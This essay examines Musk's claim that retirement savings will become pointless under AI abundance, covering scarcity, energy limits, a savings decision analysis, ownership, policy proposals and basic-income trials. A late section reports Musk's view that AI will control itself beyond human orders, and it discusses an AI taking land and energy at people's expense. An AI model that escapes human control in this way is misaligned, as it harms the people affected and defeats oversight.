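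Noude (2026) writes in the French-language report *Retraite* that Musk promised future retirees a home, health care and entertainment. In The Singju Post's transcript, the host, Peter Diamandis, makes that promise. When Diamandis asked how a universal high income would work, Musk said he was open to ideas and hadn't figured it all out.

### What money does

Musk told The Economist in July that people want money for goods and services, and that robots will supply more of these than anyone can consume. Lichtenberg reports that he has also called money "a database for labor allocation". On that view, money is a record used to direct people to some jobs rather than others, and it has no use once nobody has to work.

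But money has uses besides directing labour. It determines who gets something that several people want, records what people are owed, and lets them compare the value of unlike things, such as a holiday and a new boiler.

If robots can make as many shirts as anyone wants, nobody needs money to decide who gets one. But if 50 families want the same seafront house, 49 have to go without, however many robots there are. A town that abolished prices would need a queue, a lottery or an official to decide who gets it, and the other families would soon offer that family something in exchange for it.

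Savings and other records of what people are owed would keep their value as long as there was something scarce to spend them on. People would also still need to compare different uses of scarce resources. In September Musk told China Media Group, a state broadcaster, that it wasn't clear to him that money would even matter, and that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle" (Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*). But a castle takes land, stone and electricity. If the same stone and electricity could go into a hospital, somebody has to weigh one use against the other, and the values they use to do so are prices even if nobody pays with money.

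Musk seems to accept this. On the podcast he said the future currency would "essentially just be wattage", meaning the amount of power someone can use. According to Longport, he predicted in March that AI would ignore human money and care only about energy and mass, or "wattage and tonnage".

Those units would help an engineer choose between two bridge designs, but they would be poor measures of what people want. Two identical flats, one overlooking a park and the other a motorway, weigh the same and use the same amount of power, yet most people would much prefer the one by the park. If its owner could charge more kilowatt-hours for it, energy would have become money.

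### What would stay scarce

The seafront house is a *positional good*, which cannot be made plentiful because its value depends on its location, rarity or rank. Robots could build an exact copy of the house inland, but not on the seafront. They could also paint a perfect copy of a Vermeer, but this would not increase the number of originals.

Cheap goods could make good locations more expensive. Suppose a household has a steady income of $50,000 and spends $10,000 of it on the land under its home and $40,000 on everything else. If everything else becomes 90% cheaper, the same purchases cost only $4,000, leaving up to $46,000 for land. Its neighbours would also have more to spend, so where the number of good sites is fixed, they would bid against each other, and part of the gain from cheap goods would go to landowners. In Noude's report, Conor Kelly, a financial adviser who describes himself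 as a Musk fan, similarly expects abundance to raise the value of limited assets such as property.

Musk told Nikhil Kamath that people would no longer have to live in a city for their job, according to The Singju Post. That would reduce demand for homes near offices, and robots could build new towns on cheap land. But this would only partly ease competition for homes, because people also want to live near their parents or the coast. Varghese points out in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* that even if robots make an apartment block cheaper to build, rents near a particular school still depend on how many homes are there and how many people want them.

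Minerals are scarce in a weaker sense. Copper doesn't disappear when it's used, and cheap robots would make it worthwhile to recycle more of it and to mine poorer ores. Other people's time is more strictly limited. Lichtenberg quotes an online critic who objected that nurses and police officers won't work for free. That objection fails if robots can do those jobs, but it holds when the customer wants a particular person, such as a popular singer, who can perform at only one wedding at a time.

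Positional goods, such as a Vermeer or a performance by a famous wedding singer, are a good reason to expect money to remain in use. They are a weak reason to save for retirement, though, because most people can live well without them. Housing is the exception, because everyone needs to live somewhere.

### Energy

Musk himself has warned about a shortage of electricity. In late August he wrote that, by consensus estimate, about 15 gigawatts of the AI computing equipment made in 2027 could not be switched on that year. Running it would take roughly the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. He added that power stations alone wouldn't solve the problem, because data centres also need transformers, wiring and cooling (24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026)).

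Days later he told the G20 meeting that production of AI chips was growing by 40 to 50% a year and the power supply outside China by only 10 to 20%, according to 凤凰网. He presumably meant power for data centres, since total electricity generation grows much more slowly. If there is just enough power for all the chips at first, and chips then grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, about a fifth of the chips would have no power after one year and half would have none after three. In practice, companies would stop buying chips they couldn't use, so computing would grow only as fast as its power supply.

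凤凰网 also cites a JPMorgan report, based on satellite images, which found that builders had not started work on more than 60% of the data centres due for completion in 2027. The reasons included a lack of power and local opposition, and robots can do little to reduce that opposition.

In January, Musk had said there was "not going to be some energy crisis". He was talking about the long run, when he expects solar power to supply far more energy than people now use. For the nearer term, he suggested batteries. American power plants can produce about 1.1 terawatts at their peak, but the country uses only about half a terawatt on average, so batteries charged when demand is low could double the energy supplied each year without new plants. Doubling is optimistic, because some of the capacity is wind and solar, which can't run at full power all day. But the 15-gigawatt shortfall is only 3% of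 average American use, so a small part of the gain would cover it if the wires could carry the extra power.

A billion robots, each drawing 500 watts while working and working three-quarters of the time, would use an average of 375 gigawatts, or about a tenth of the world's present electricity. Adding that over ten years would take about 1% of today's supply each year, which is feasible, though the computing behind the robots would need additional electricity. A shortage of energy is therefore more likely to slow the abundance Musk predicts than to prevent it. While energy is scarce, data centres and households will compete for it, and people will have to pay for what they use.

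### Saving as a decision under uncertainty

Readers can judge Musk's advice without deciding whether his prediction is right. Take a 45-year-old who brings home $5,000 a month and has no savings. She can put $500 a month into a retirement fund until she is 65, or she can spend it. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it will grow to about $183,000 in today's money, enough to pay her about $970 a month until she is 90. Terzo puts the average Social Security retirement benefit at $2,095 a month. The table shows what she would have to live on after 65.

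| | Abundance arrives and reaches her | Abundance doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| She saves | Whatever she wants, after spending 10% less for 20 years | About $3,065 a month |
| She doesn't save | Whatever she wants | $2,095 a month |

If Musk is right, she will have cut her spending by a tenth for 20 years unnecessarily, though she will still have had $4,500 a month. She would lose more if she didn't save and he was wrong, because her income would be nearly a third lower for 25 years, when she has much less to spare. The standard Medicare premium would reduce the $2,095 to about $1,892 before rent and food.

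Her benefit could also be smaller. Fortune reports that Social Security is less than six years from a 22% cut, which would reduce a $2,095 benefit to about $1,634. The economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher called Musk's words "especially dangerous" because a cut is likely, according to a summary by Briefly. Many people already rely on the programme more than they planned to. Terzo reports that 36% of workers expect it to be a major source of income, while 66% of retirees say it is their main one.

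A simple calculation shows how confident in Musk she would have to be. Assume that a given percentage change in spending matters equally to her at any income. Not saving is then the better choice only if the chance that she will need the money is below

20 × ln(5,000/4,500) ÷ (25 × ln(3,065/2,095)) ≈ 22%

She would have to be at least 78% sure that her savings will be useless. If she also cares about the future 2% less for each year she has to wait, the figure falls to about 65%.

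Musk puts the chance of a "benign scenario" at 80%. Someone who relies on that scenario instead of saving for retirement also needs it to arrive before she is 65, and she needs a share of the output. If she gives each of these three conditions an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51%.

Saving now is also easier to reverse than waiting. If she saves for five years and the economy then takes off, she can stop and spend the $30,000 she has put aside. If she waits until 55 to see whether it takes off, and it doesn't, she will have to save about $1,245 a month to reach the same $183,000. Varghese similarly argues that by the time people know what rent and care will cost them in retirement, they may have few working years left to make up a shortfall.

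The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* suggests that readers may find the advice liberating or alarming, depending on how close they are to retirement. Musk told The Economist to expect abundance by 2036, but a 60-year-old who plans to retire at 65 will need her savings before then.

The advice also does not apply to emergency savings, which are for problems such as a broken car or a lost job. Musk expects the transition to be "bumpy", with social unrest alongside the prosperity. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months' expenses.

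The financial advisers who replied to the January podcast, in a Yahoo Finance column that Noude summarises, mostly agreed with one another. Pam Krueger, who runs an adviser-matching service, said that if the future turns out cheaper than expected, savers will simply be better prepared. Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, recalled that only some of the futuristic promises of his childhood had come true in 60 years. Kelly argued that people have always used some form of money, from shells to digital payments, and that it is hard to imagine money disappearing soon (Prime Capital Financial).

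Kelly's historical argument is the weakest of these, because no earlier society had machines that could do all its work. Advisers tend to earn more when their clients save more, so they have an interest in the answer, as Musk does. But anyone can check Krueger's argument against the table without having to trust her.

### If machines do the work but the income isn't shared

The table leaves out a third possibility, in which robots produce abundance but no government pays people a high income. She might then lose her job at 55 and have no claim on what the robots make. Varghese describes a mild version, in which AI cuts a household's bills by 100 dirhams a month but its pay falls by 400. The household is 300 dirhams a month worse off, even though costs have fallen as Musk predicts.

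In this case savings would matter more than they do now, if they were invested in shares or other productive assets. Value Research, an Indian investment research firm, argues that when pay from jobs shrinks, people can get a real share of the abundance only by owning the things that produce it. If US output grew from $31 trillion to $107 trillion and capital's share of income rose from 40% to 90%, total income from capital would rise nearly eightfold. Existing shareholders' income would rise by less, because much of the increase would go to whoever paid for the new robots.

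Even then, shares would be risky. Investors may already have paid too much for them, and competition could mean that the gains go to customers as lower prices instead of to shareholders as profits, as Varghese notes. Investors who buy a fund that holds many companies at least don't have to guess which robot maker will win. Cash would buy more if prices fell, but it would lose much of its value if governments printed the money for a universal high income.

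Musk is well placed for this outcome. When Diamandis asked about his fortune, he said it was a percentage of the companies he had built, not money in a bank account (Rogelberg). Someone who followed his advice and saved nothing would have no such stake.

### The case for saving less

The best argument for Musk's view is that people can save too much. Someone who expects to be far richer at 65 than at 45 has good reason to spend more now, while an extra $500 still makes a difference to her. She might use the money to train for another job, or to work shorter hours while her children are small, since she can't get that time with them later.

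The worst outcome is also a reason to spend rather than save. When Musk said that saving wouldn't matter, Diamandis replied, "Either we're not going to be here", and Musk added that otherwise people wouldn't need to save. If AI kills everyone, retirement savings are as useless as they would be in a world of plenty. A person who puts the chance of shared abundance at 60% and of catastrophe at 10% therefore sees a 70% chance that she won't need the money.

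So anyone who takes Musk's prediction seriously should probably save less. In the same calculation, with the 2% allowance for waiting, the 45-year-old does best to save about $1,620 a month if she is certain she will need the money. That falls to about $660 if she thinks there is a 50% chance she will need it, and to zero only when she is about 73% sure she won't. For someone with a good pension, it would fall to zero at a lower probability.

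Varghese suggests waiting for evidence in the household budget before saving less. Doing so could make sense once housing or care costs have fallen and stayed down, or once a dependable new income has begun. He adds that someone who works in one country and plans to retire in another would also need to know which country would pay that income.

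## Who would own the machines and secure the income

When machines do the work, the income goes first to whoever owns them. Everyone else needs a job, a share in the machines or a transfer from the owners. If the jobs disappear, only shares and transfers remain, so whether people can live without working depends on ownership and politics. Someone who stops saving because she expects abundance is therefore relying on other people to pay her.

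### Who owns capital now

American workers' share of income in the nonfarm business sector had already fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Much of the decline came before ChatGPT's release, so it is poor evidence of AI's effects.

Wealth is much more concentrated than wages. In late 2025, the richest 1% of US households held about 32% of household wealth and the poorer half held about 2.5%, according to the Federal Reserve. Company shares, the closest thing most people can own to a robot or a data centre, are even more concentrated, with the richest 1% owning about 50% of them and the poorer half about 1%.

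Suppose robots raise US output to $107 trillion, wages disappear and all the income goes to shareholders in today's proportions. Adults in the richest 1% would receive an average of about $20 million a year, and those in the poorer half about $8,000. The share-ownership figures exclude workplace pensions, which would add something. Even so, although the economy would be more than three times as large, the poorer half would be much poorer than they are now.

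In 虎嗅网's Chinese version of Musk's October interview, Walter Isaacson asks whether computing power, advanced medicine and basic automated services should become public infrastructure before the transition. Musk replies that net worth will mean little once productivity rises sharply and that his own shares will be taxed very heavily in future, but he doesn't address the proposal.

### What people lose when nobody needs their work

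A nurse can ask for better pay because the hospital would struggle if she left. If a robot can do her job for $2.20 an hour, the hospital has no reason to pay her more to stay.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they couldn't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may lose power. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and both will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI plots against anyone.

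People who lose economic influence might hope to recover it through politics, for example by voting for higher taxes on the owners of robots. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because economic power also buys political power. Novak cites a report that Musk planned to spend about $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections. As a share of a $1.1 trillion fortune, that is like someone with $100,000 spending $18.

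A change in where tax revenue comes from could also weaken people's influence. The US government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so it has a financial reason to want people healthy, educated and employed. If most of the revenue came from a handful of robot makers and AI companies, the government would have a stronger reason to favor those companies.

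Some oil-rich states already work like this, because a small workforce can produce enough oil to pay for the government. Ross (2001) compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers use the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that they became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there. A government can therefore manage without much help from its people, but oil states are weak evidence that an established democracy would stop listening to them.

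### Votes and public funds

People without jobs can still vote. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24, and politicians in both parties are wary of cutting pensions. If nearly everyone lived on a government payment, almost all voters would want to protect it.

That is a good reply to the claim that people who don't work have no power, but it is less reassuring about a world in which hardly anyone works. Today's pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire themselves and would have to support their parents without pensions. A vote also matters only if officials count it honestly and the loser leaves office. A government with robot police would need fewer people's cooperation to ignore the result.

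Norway is the most encouraging example among the oil states. Its public fund invests oil revenue abroad and is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly $11,000 per person, through the ordinary budget rather than as cash payments. But Norway was a democracy with an effective tax system before it found oil in 1969, and it still needs most of its adults to work, so it has never had to share its wealth with people whose labour had no value.

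Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly cash dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the payment in 2025 was $1,000. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators have continued to set lower amounts. Voters can therefore keep a dividend going for decades and still be unable to count on its size, which would be a serious problem for anyone with no other income.

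Kuwait's government gives its citizens free health care, subsidies and public jobs, and most citizens kept these benefits when the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population, receive far less. A universal high income could similarly be generous to citizens while giving them no say in how long it lasted. The word "universal" also doesn't specify which country's residents would receive it.

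### If the jobs go before the payments begin

Musk expects a universal high income and social unrest to arrive "simultaneously" during the three to seven years that worry him most, according to Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk On AI Replacing Jobs*, an undated blog post about his January interview with Peter Diamandis. The post also attributes to Musk a remark about retirement that The Singju Post's transcript attributes to Diamandis, so the estimate of three to seven years could also be Diamandis's.

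Counting from January 2026, that period would end between 2029 and 2033. Musk didn't explain why people with a high income would riot. They might resent losing their occupations, or they might lose their jobs before the income arrives.

His forecasts make the second explanation likely. He expects AI to automate computer work first. AI without robots would not raise output enough to pay for a high income, so office workers could lose their jobs years before the payments became affordable.

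Existing unemployment insurance would not fill that gap. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks, and it usually replaces less than half of a person's former wage. The recent average of roughly $480 a week comes to about $12,500 over 26 weeks. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive anything, because many have used up their benefits, left their last job voluntarily or never had one that qualified.

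A bookkeeper who lost her job in January 2028 would receive her last unemployment payment that July. If a universal high income began in January 2033, she would have gone four and a half years without benefits. She could look for other work, but she would be competing with other bookkeepers who had also lost their jobs.

A slow decline in hiring might not put the same pressure on governments to act as a sudden crisis does. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. The pandemic had put millions of people out of work at once, in every state, and everyone could see why. AI's effect so far looks more like a graduate sending out 200 applications and hearing nothing.

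Workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them, but they have little reason to use it to demand payments while most of them have jobs. Legislators could address this by passing a law now that starts payments automatically if employment collapses. A later government could still repeal the law, but that would be harder than never creating the payments, because voters would already expect them.

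### The proposals of 2026

Most American proposals would help people to find or keep jobs. Few would give them an income without one.

| Who proposed it | Where the money would come from | What people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Tax on AI tokens or revenue | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Warren | Taxes on data centres' energy, on wealth and on corporate profits | Health care, guaranteed jobs and education |
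| Senator Wyden | Higher taxes on data centres and tech companies | Help for workers displaced by AI |
| Senator Kelly | Taxes on tech companies | A fund for workers, jobseekers and communities |
| Senator Sanders | Half the shares of certain AI companies | Direct payments |
| Sam Altman, reportedly | 5% of the shares of leading AI companies | A stake held by a public fund |
| Bill Gates | Taxes on AI tokens and robots | Some jobs that only people may do |

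Elizabeth Warren replied to Musk in a June post, reproduced in LampLighter's *Musk in 2025* (2026), that if he is right about AI replacing half of all jobs, a few billionaires could take the country's wealth while workers fall behind. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes her plan, which includes a tax on the energy that data centres use. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $88 million, regardless of its profits. She would spend the money on services and on guaranteeing every American a good job. The job guarantee would protect people from unemployment, but they would still have to work.

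The House bill is better designed for an uncertain future because its tax rates would rise with unemployment. As long as unemployment was 5% or less, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). At the 3% rate, every $100 billion of revenue would yield $3 billion, or about $11 per American adult.

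But unemployment would be a poor trigger in the world Musk predicts. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If jobs became so scarce that most people gave up looking, the unemployment rate could fall, and the tax rate would fall with it. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs, or on the share of national income that goes to workers, would avoid this problem.

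Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* would create a dedicated federal trust fund, according to his press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) presents the proposal as part of the Democrats' effort to work out a clear position on AI. An aide told Roll Call that Ron Wyden wants a wage-security programme for employees whose jobs are cut because of AI, which is closer to an income than Kelly's fund. One problem would be proving that AI caused the job cuts.

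Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants society to keep some work "Human Reserved". He made the proposal in an August essay, *The turbulent AI era is here*, which Combs (2026) covers in *Bill Gates wants jobs reserved for humans amid AI boom*. He also suggests phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes his complaint that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year owes about $4,600 in payroll tax, but owes none on a robot.

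Reserving some jobs for people would keep them needed and so preserve their power to strike or resign, which no payment can do. But the reserved work would be more expensive, or worse, than a machine's. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) raises the questions of which jobs would qualify and who would decide. The rule would also be hard to enforce. If the law reserved teaching for people, a school could employ one teacher to sit in a room where AI taught 200 children. Gates said that his proposed tax changes would be bigger than any in his lifetime, at a time when politics is more polarised than ever.

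### Public stakes in AI companies

Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest towards changing who owns the machines. Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as its targets. Each company would make a one-time transfer of half its equity, and a seven-member commission would manage the shares and make direct payments to the public as their value grew. The government would also get votes and board seats. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

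Altman has reportedly floated a much smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). President Trump is also interested. According to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026), he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, though Anthropic was staying out of the plan to donate shares. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but in June it had no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies.

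*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) is the source for that last point and for OpenAI's value. At $850 billion, a 5% stake would cover a one-time payment of about $160 to each American adult. A 50% stake is worth about $1,600 per adult, and a fund that paid out 4% of that each year would give each adult $64. If OpenAI became 20 times as valuable, the yearly payment would be about $1,270. Adding other companies would help, but the fund would produce a high income only if AI companies came to own a very large part of the economy.

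These plans also focus on AI developers, while Musk expects most of the new output to come from robots. If he is right, a fund that held half of OpenAI and nothing in Tesla or the Chinese robot makers would miss much of the income. A fund that bought shares in every large company would be safer, but it would cost the government far more.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that relied on AI companies' dividends to pay everyone an income would hesitate to order a company to withdraw a profitable but dangerous model. It could reduce this conflict of interest by holding non-voting shares and leaving regulation to a separate agency, but it would still lose revenue when the agency acted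 against a profitable model.

### Whether any of this will become law

In June, Roll Call found little momentum behind the many AI bills in Congress. None of the proposals in the table appears to have passed either chamber since then. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Proposals with support from both parties are more modest. Four senators want better federal records of layoffs caused by AI and a study of rapid retraining. Better records could be useful because paying people who lose their jobs to AI would require a way to identify those job losses. Two House members propose a tax credit that would cover 30% of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

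Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere, probably to China's benefit. A company can build its next data centre abroad, but it can't move its American customers as easily, so a tax on sales would be harder to avoid than a tax on the machines. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad".

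Other critics think it is too early to act. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs hadn't come true. He prefers tax reforms that would be sensible however AI develops. That makes sense for this year's budget, but a public fund takes decades to grow. If the government waits for mass unemployment before buying shares, they will already be expensive.

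Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January that the wealthy should support redistribution out of self-interest, because if billionaires don't back a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". His argument assumes that the public would still have some power to impose one. People whose work nobody needs might have less of that power, which is another reason to settle redistribution early.

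### The dispute over free bread

Musk has promised people government checks, but he has also criticised governments for giving things away. In late August he shared a long post on X about ancient Rome's free grain, adding that "they faced the same issues in Ancient Rome". Handre, the account that wrote the post, said that 40,000 citizens received grain in 73 BC and 320,000 in 46 BC, and that the state still had to feed them when conquest stopped bringing in money. Handre concluded that distributing dependency also distributes "political power to whoever controls the distribution".

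Novak argues that Musk can't consistently hold both views. He asks why only people in the future should get a generous safety net, and how robots would create one. He notes that Americans have far better machines than in 1826, but they got Medicare and food stamps because the government created them. He also objects that Musk supports a party whose 2025 budget law has, by Novak's account, taken food benefits from about 4 million people.

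Musk doesn't seem to have answered this criticism, but his earlier statements suggest a reply. In January he said the payments depended on output growing faster than the money supply. Rome had to take its grain from farmers in Sicily and Egypt, whereas robots could produce food without taking anybody's labour. A person can therefore consistently oppose free provision while goods are scarce and support it once they are plentiful.

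That reply addresses the cost of free provision but not dependence, which was the point of the post he shared. Everyone who lived on a universal high income would depend on whoever controlled it, far more than a Roman who had a trade as well as his monthly grain. If Musk agrees with the post, he has a strong reason to want the income protected from politicians, perhaps by giving people shares of their own, though he hasn't proposed that.

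Roman history also contradicts the post's claim that free grain made later reform impossible. According to the historian Suetonius, Julius Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000. Caesar had just won a civil war and didn't need the recipients' votes.

### Whether people would still be in control

A tax, a public fund and a dividend all depend on people being able to enforce them, and in October Musk doubted that people would be able to. He told Isaacson that AI will control itself and that not even the supposedly rich will control it, according to *ABD'li milyarder Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The Chinese and Ukrainian accounts of his remarks agree. In the Chinese account, he says people will no longer be able to give binding orders to a system thousands or millions of times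 more intelligent than they are.

Musk thinks such an AI would probably leave people alone. InternetUA reports that he compared this to how people don't try to manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle. He also hopes developers can make AI curious and truthful, because he thinks a curious AI would find a universe with people more interesting than one without them.

An AI might keep people alive out of curiosity, but curiosity is a weak reason to make them rich. Biologists are fascinated by chimpanzees but don't share their wealth with them, and that fascination hasn't kept chimpanzees safe. They are endangered, largely because of hunting and because people with nothing against them cleared their forests to use the land. An AI that took more land and energy for its own projects could harm people in the same way.

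To make AI safer, Musk proposes that rival companies test each other's most advanced models before release. The tests would last a week according to the Chinese account, or a week or two according to *Elon Musk on AI*. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to report them, so they might well catch a model that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A week of tests is much less likely to establish how a system far more intelligent than its testers would behave years later.

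If Musk is right that AI will control itself, owning the companies that make it won't secure anyone's income, because a share is a claim on a company's profits and has value only while a court can make the company pay.

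## What people do when they do not need a job

At VivaTech in 2024, Musk said that if everyone had a secure income, the remaining question would be about meaning. If computers and robots can do everything better than you, he asked, "does your life have meaning?" Pringle also reports Musk's tentative answer that people might give AI a purpose. In Musk's picture of the brain, the limbic system has instincts and feelings, while the cortex thinks, plans and constantly tries to keep it happy. AI could be another layer that tries to keep both happy.

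That would explain what the AI is for, but people would still have to find something worth doing all day.

People can usually enjoy doing something even if a machine does it better. An amateur pianist still plays even though she can hear far better playing on her phone. Musk's question is hardest for people who find meaning in being needed. A nurse, for example, may find her work satisfying because her patients would be worse off without her. A better robot nurse would take that satisfaction away, even if she kept her full income.

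Another response to Musk is to deny that machines will do everything better than people. In *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, a column in The Irish Times, Robertson (2026) asks what people would do with their free time and says they have three things that Musk's machines will never have. But the pianist can enjoy her evening without having any advantage over a machine.

### Why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never came

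In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, that living standards in the richest countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He expected that people would then work perhaps 15 hours a week, mainly because they would be restless without any work. In *Elon Musk Says A.I. Will Give Us a Life of Leisure*, Butterfield compares this with Musk's prediction, since Keynes also thought the lasting problem would be how to fill the free time.

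Keynes was right about output. American output per person is now roughly seven times its 1930 level. But the working week has fallen only from between 45 and 50 hours for full-time workers to an average of about 34 hours for full-time and part-time workers combined.

At today's hourly pay, Keynes's 15-hour week would bring in about 44% of what a 34-hour week does. That is still around three times the average income of 1930, which means many people could afford to work those hours if they were content with their great-grandparents' living standards. Few are, partly because there is much more to buy and they compete with their neighbours for things like houses near good schools. Keynes knew that the desire to outdo others might have no limit, but he expected it to matter less.

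Higher pay also has two opposite effects on hours. If a carpenter's pay rises from $10 to $70 an hour, she can earn her old income in a seventh of the time. But a four-hour afternoon off now costs her $280 instead of $40, so she has more reason to keep working.

Many people can't choose how many hours they work. An employer has to train each worker, and in the United States often pays for each one's health insurance, so two people working 15 hours cost more than one working 30. Laws and unions also affect working hours. Federal law made 40 hours a week the American standard in 1940, and it hasn't changed since. Germans now work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. Skidelsky (2023), in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, makes a similar point about technology in general: "It's not the machines which promise heaven or threaten hell", but the people who control them.

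People also took some of their extra leisure in retirement instead of during the workweek. More than half of American men over 65 were in the workforce in 1930, and about a quarter are now.

Keynes's mistake about hours is fairly weak evidence against Musk, because Keynes expected people to grow rich through higher wages, which make time off more expensive. In Musk's prediction, people would receive an income whether or not they worked, and their wages might be very low. If cheap robots held pay to $2.20 an hour, the carpenter would lose only $8.80 by taking a four-hour afternoon off. Better evidence comes from people who have received money without having to work for it.

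### What people do with a regular payment

Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the largest American trial of this kind. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes the trial. Two nonprofits chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All of the participants lived in Texas or Illinois, were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their households earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by 40%.

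Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower, or 2.3 points lower based on surveys alone and 6.6 based on official payroll records alone. Most of the change came from people leaving their main job or going without one for longer, possibly in part because few low-paid jobs offer flexible hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of those with jobs wanted to work either more or less than they did.

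Recipients did not leave work en masse. The trial began when unemployment was high because of the pandemic, and by the end employment had risen from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

Vivalt and her colleagues asked participants to record their days in a phone app to see where the extra time went. Most of it went to leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but they didn't start significantly more businesses or find better jobs. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year but were back at the control group's level in the second and third.

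The German trial had a more encouraging result. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 with 1,580 who didn't. They lived alone when the trial began, were aged 21 to 40 and mostly had jobs. Employment was the same in both groups. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3% of them, roughly three people, switched to part-time work. About 3% more of them enrolled in training or education.

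CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* reports that recipients averaged 40 hours a week, the same as the control group, but omits the small reduction. It also quotes Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, who said "we find no evidence that people love doing nothing". The two trials agree more closely about work than the headlines suggest. Their estimates for hours are about the same. The German group was so small that the researchers could rule out only changes in employment of more than five percentage points, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American one.

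The German and American results differ on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that the German payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and people's sense of purpose by 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.43 would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about two-thirds of it. The American improvement faded, but about 96% of the German one, measured on a combined index, remained 18 months after the last payment.

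One likely reason is that the German recipients each had the money to themselves. The American households had three members on average, so $1,000 came to about $333 a person. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and better benefits, while a poor American family could lose much of the payment to a medical bill. But the German study relied on self-reports, and disappointment at missing out could have lowered the control group's scores. The researchers tested for disappointment and think it unlikely to explain the result.

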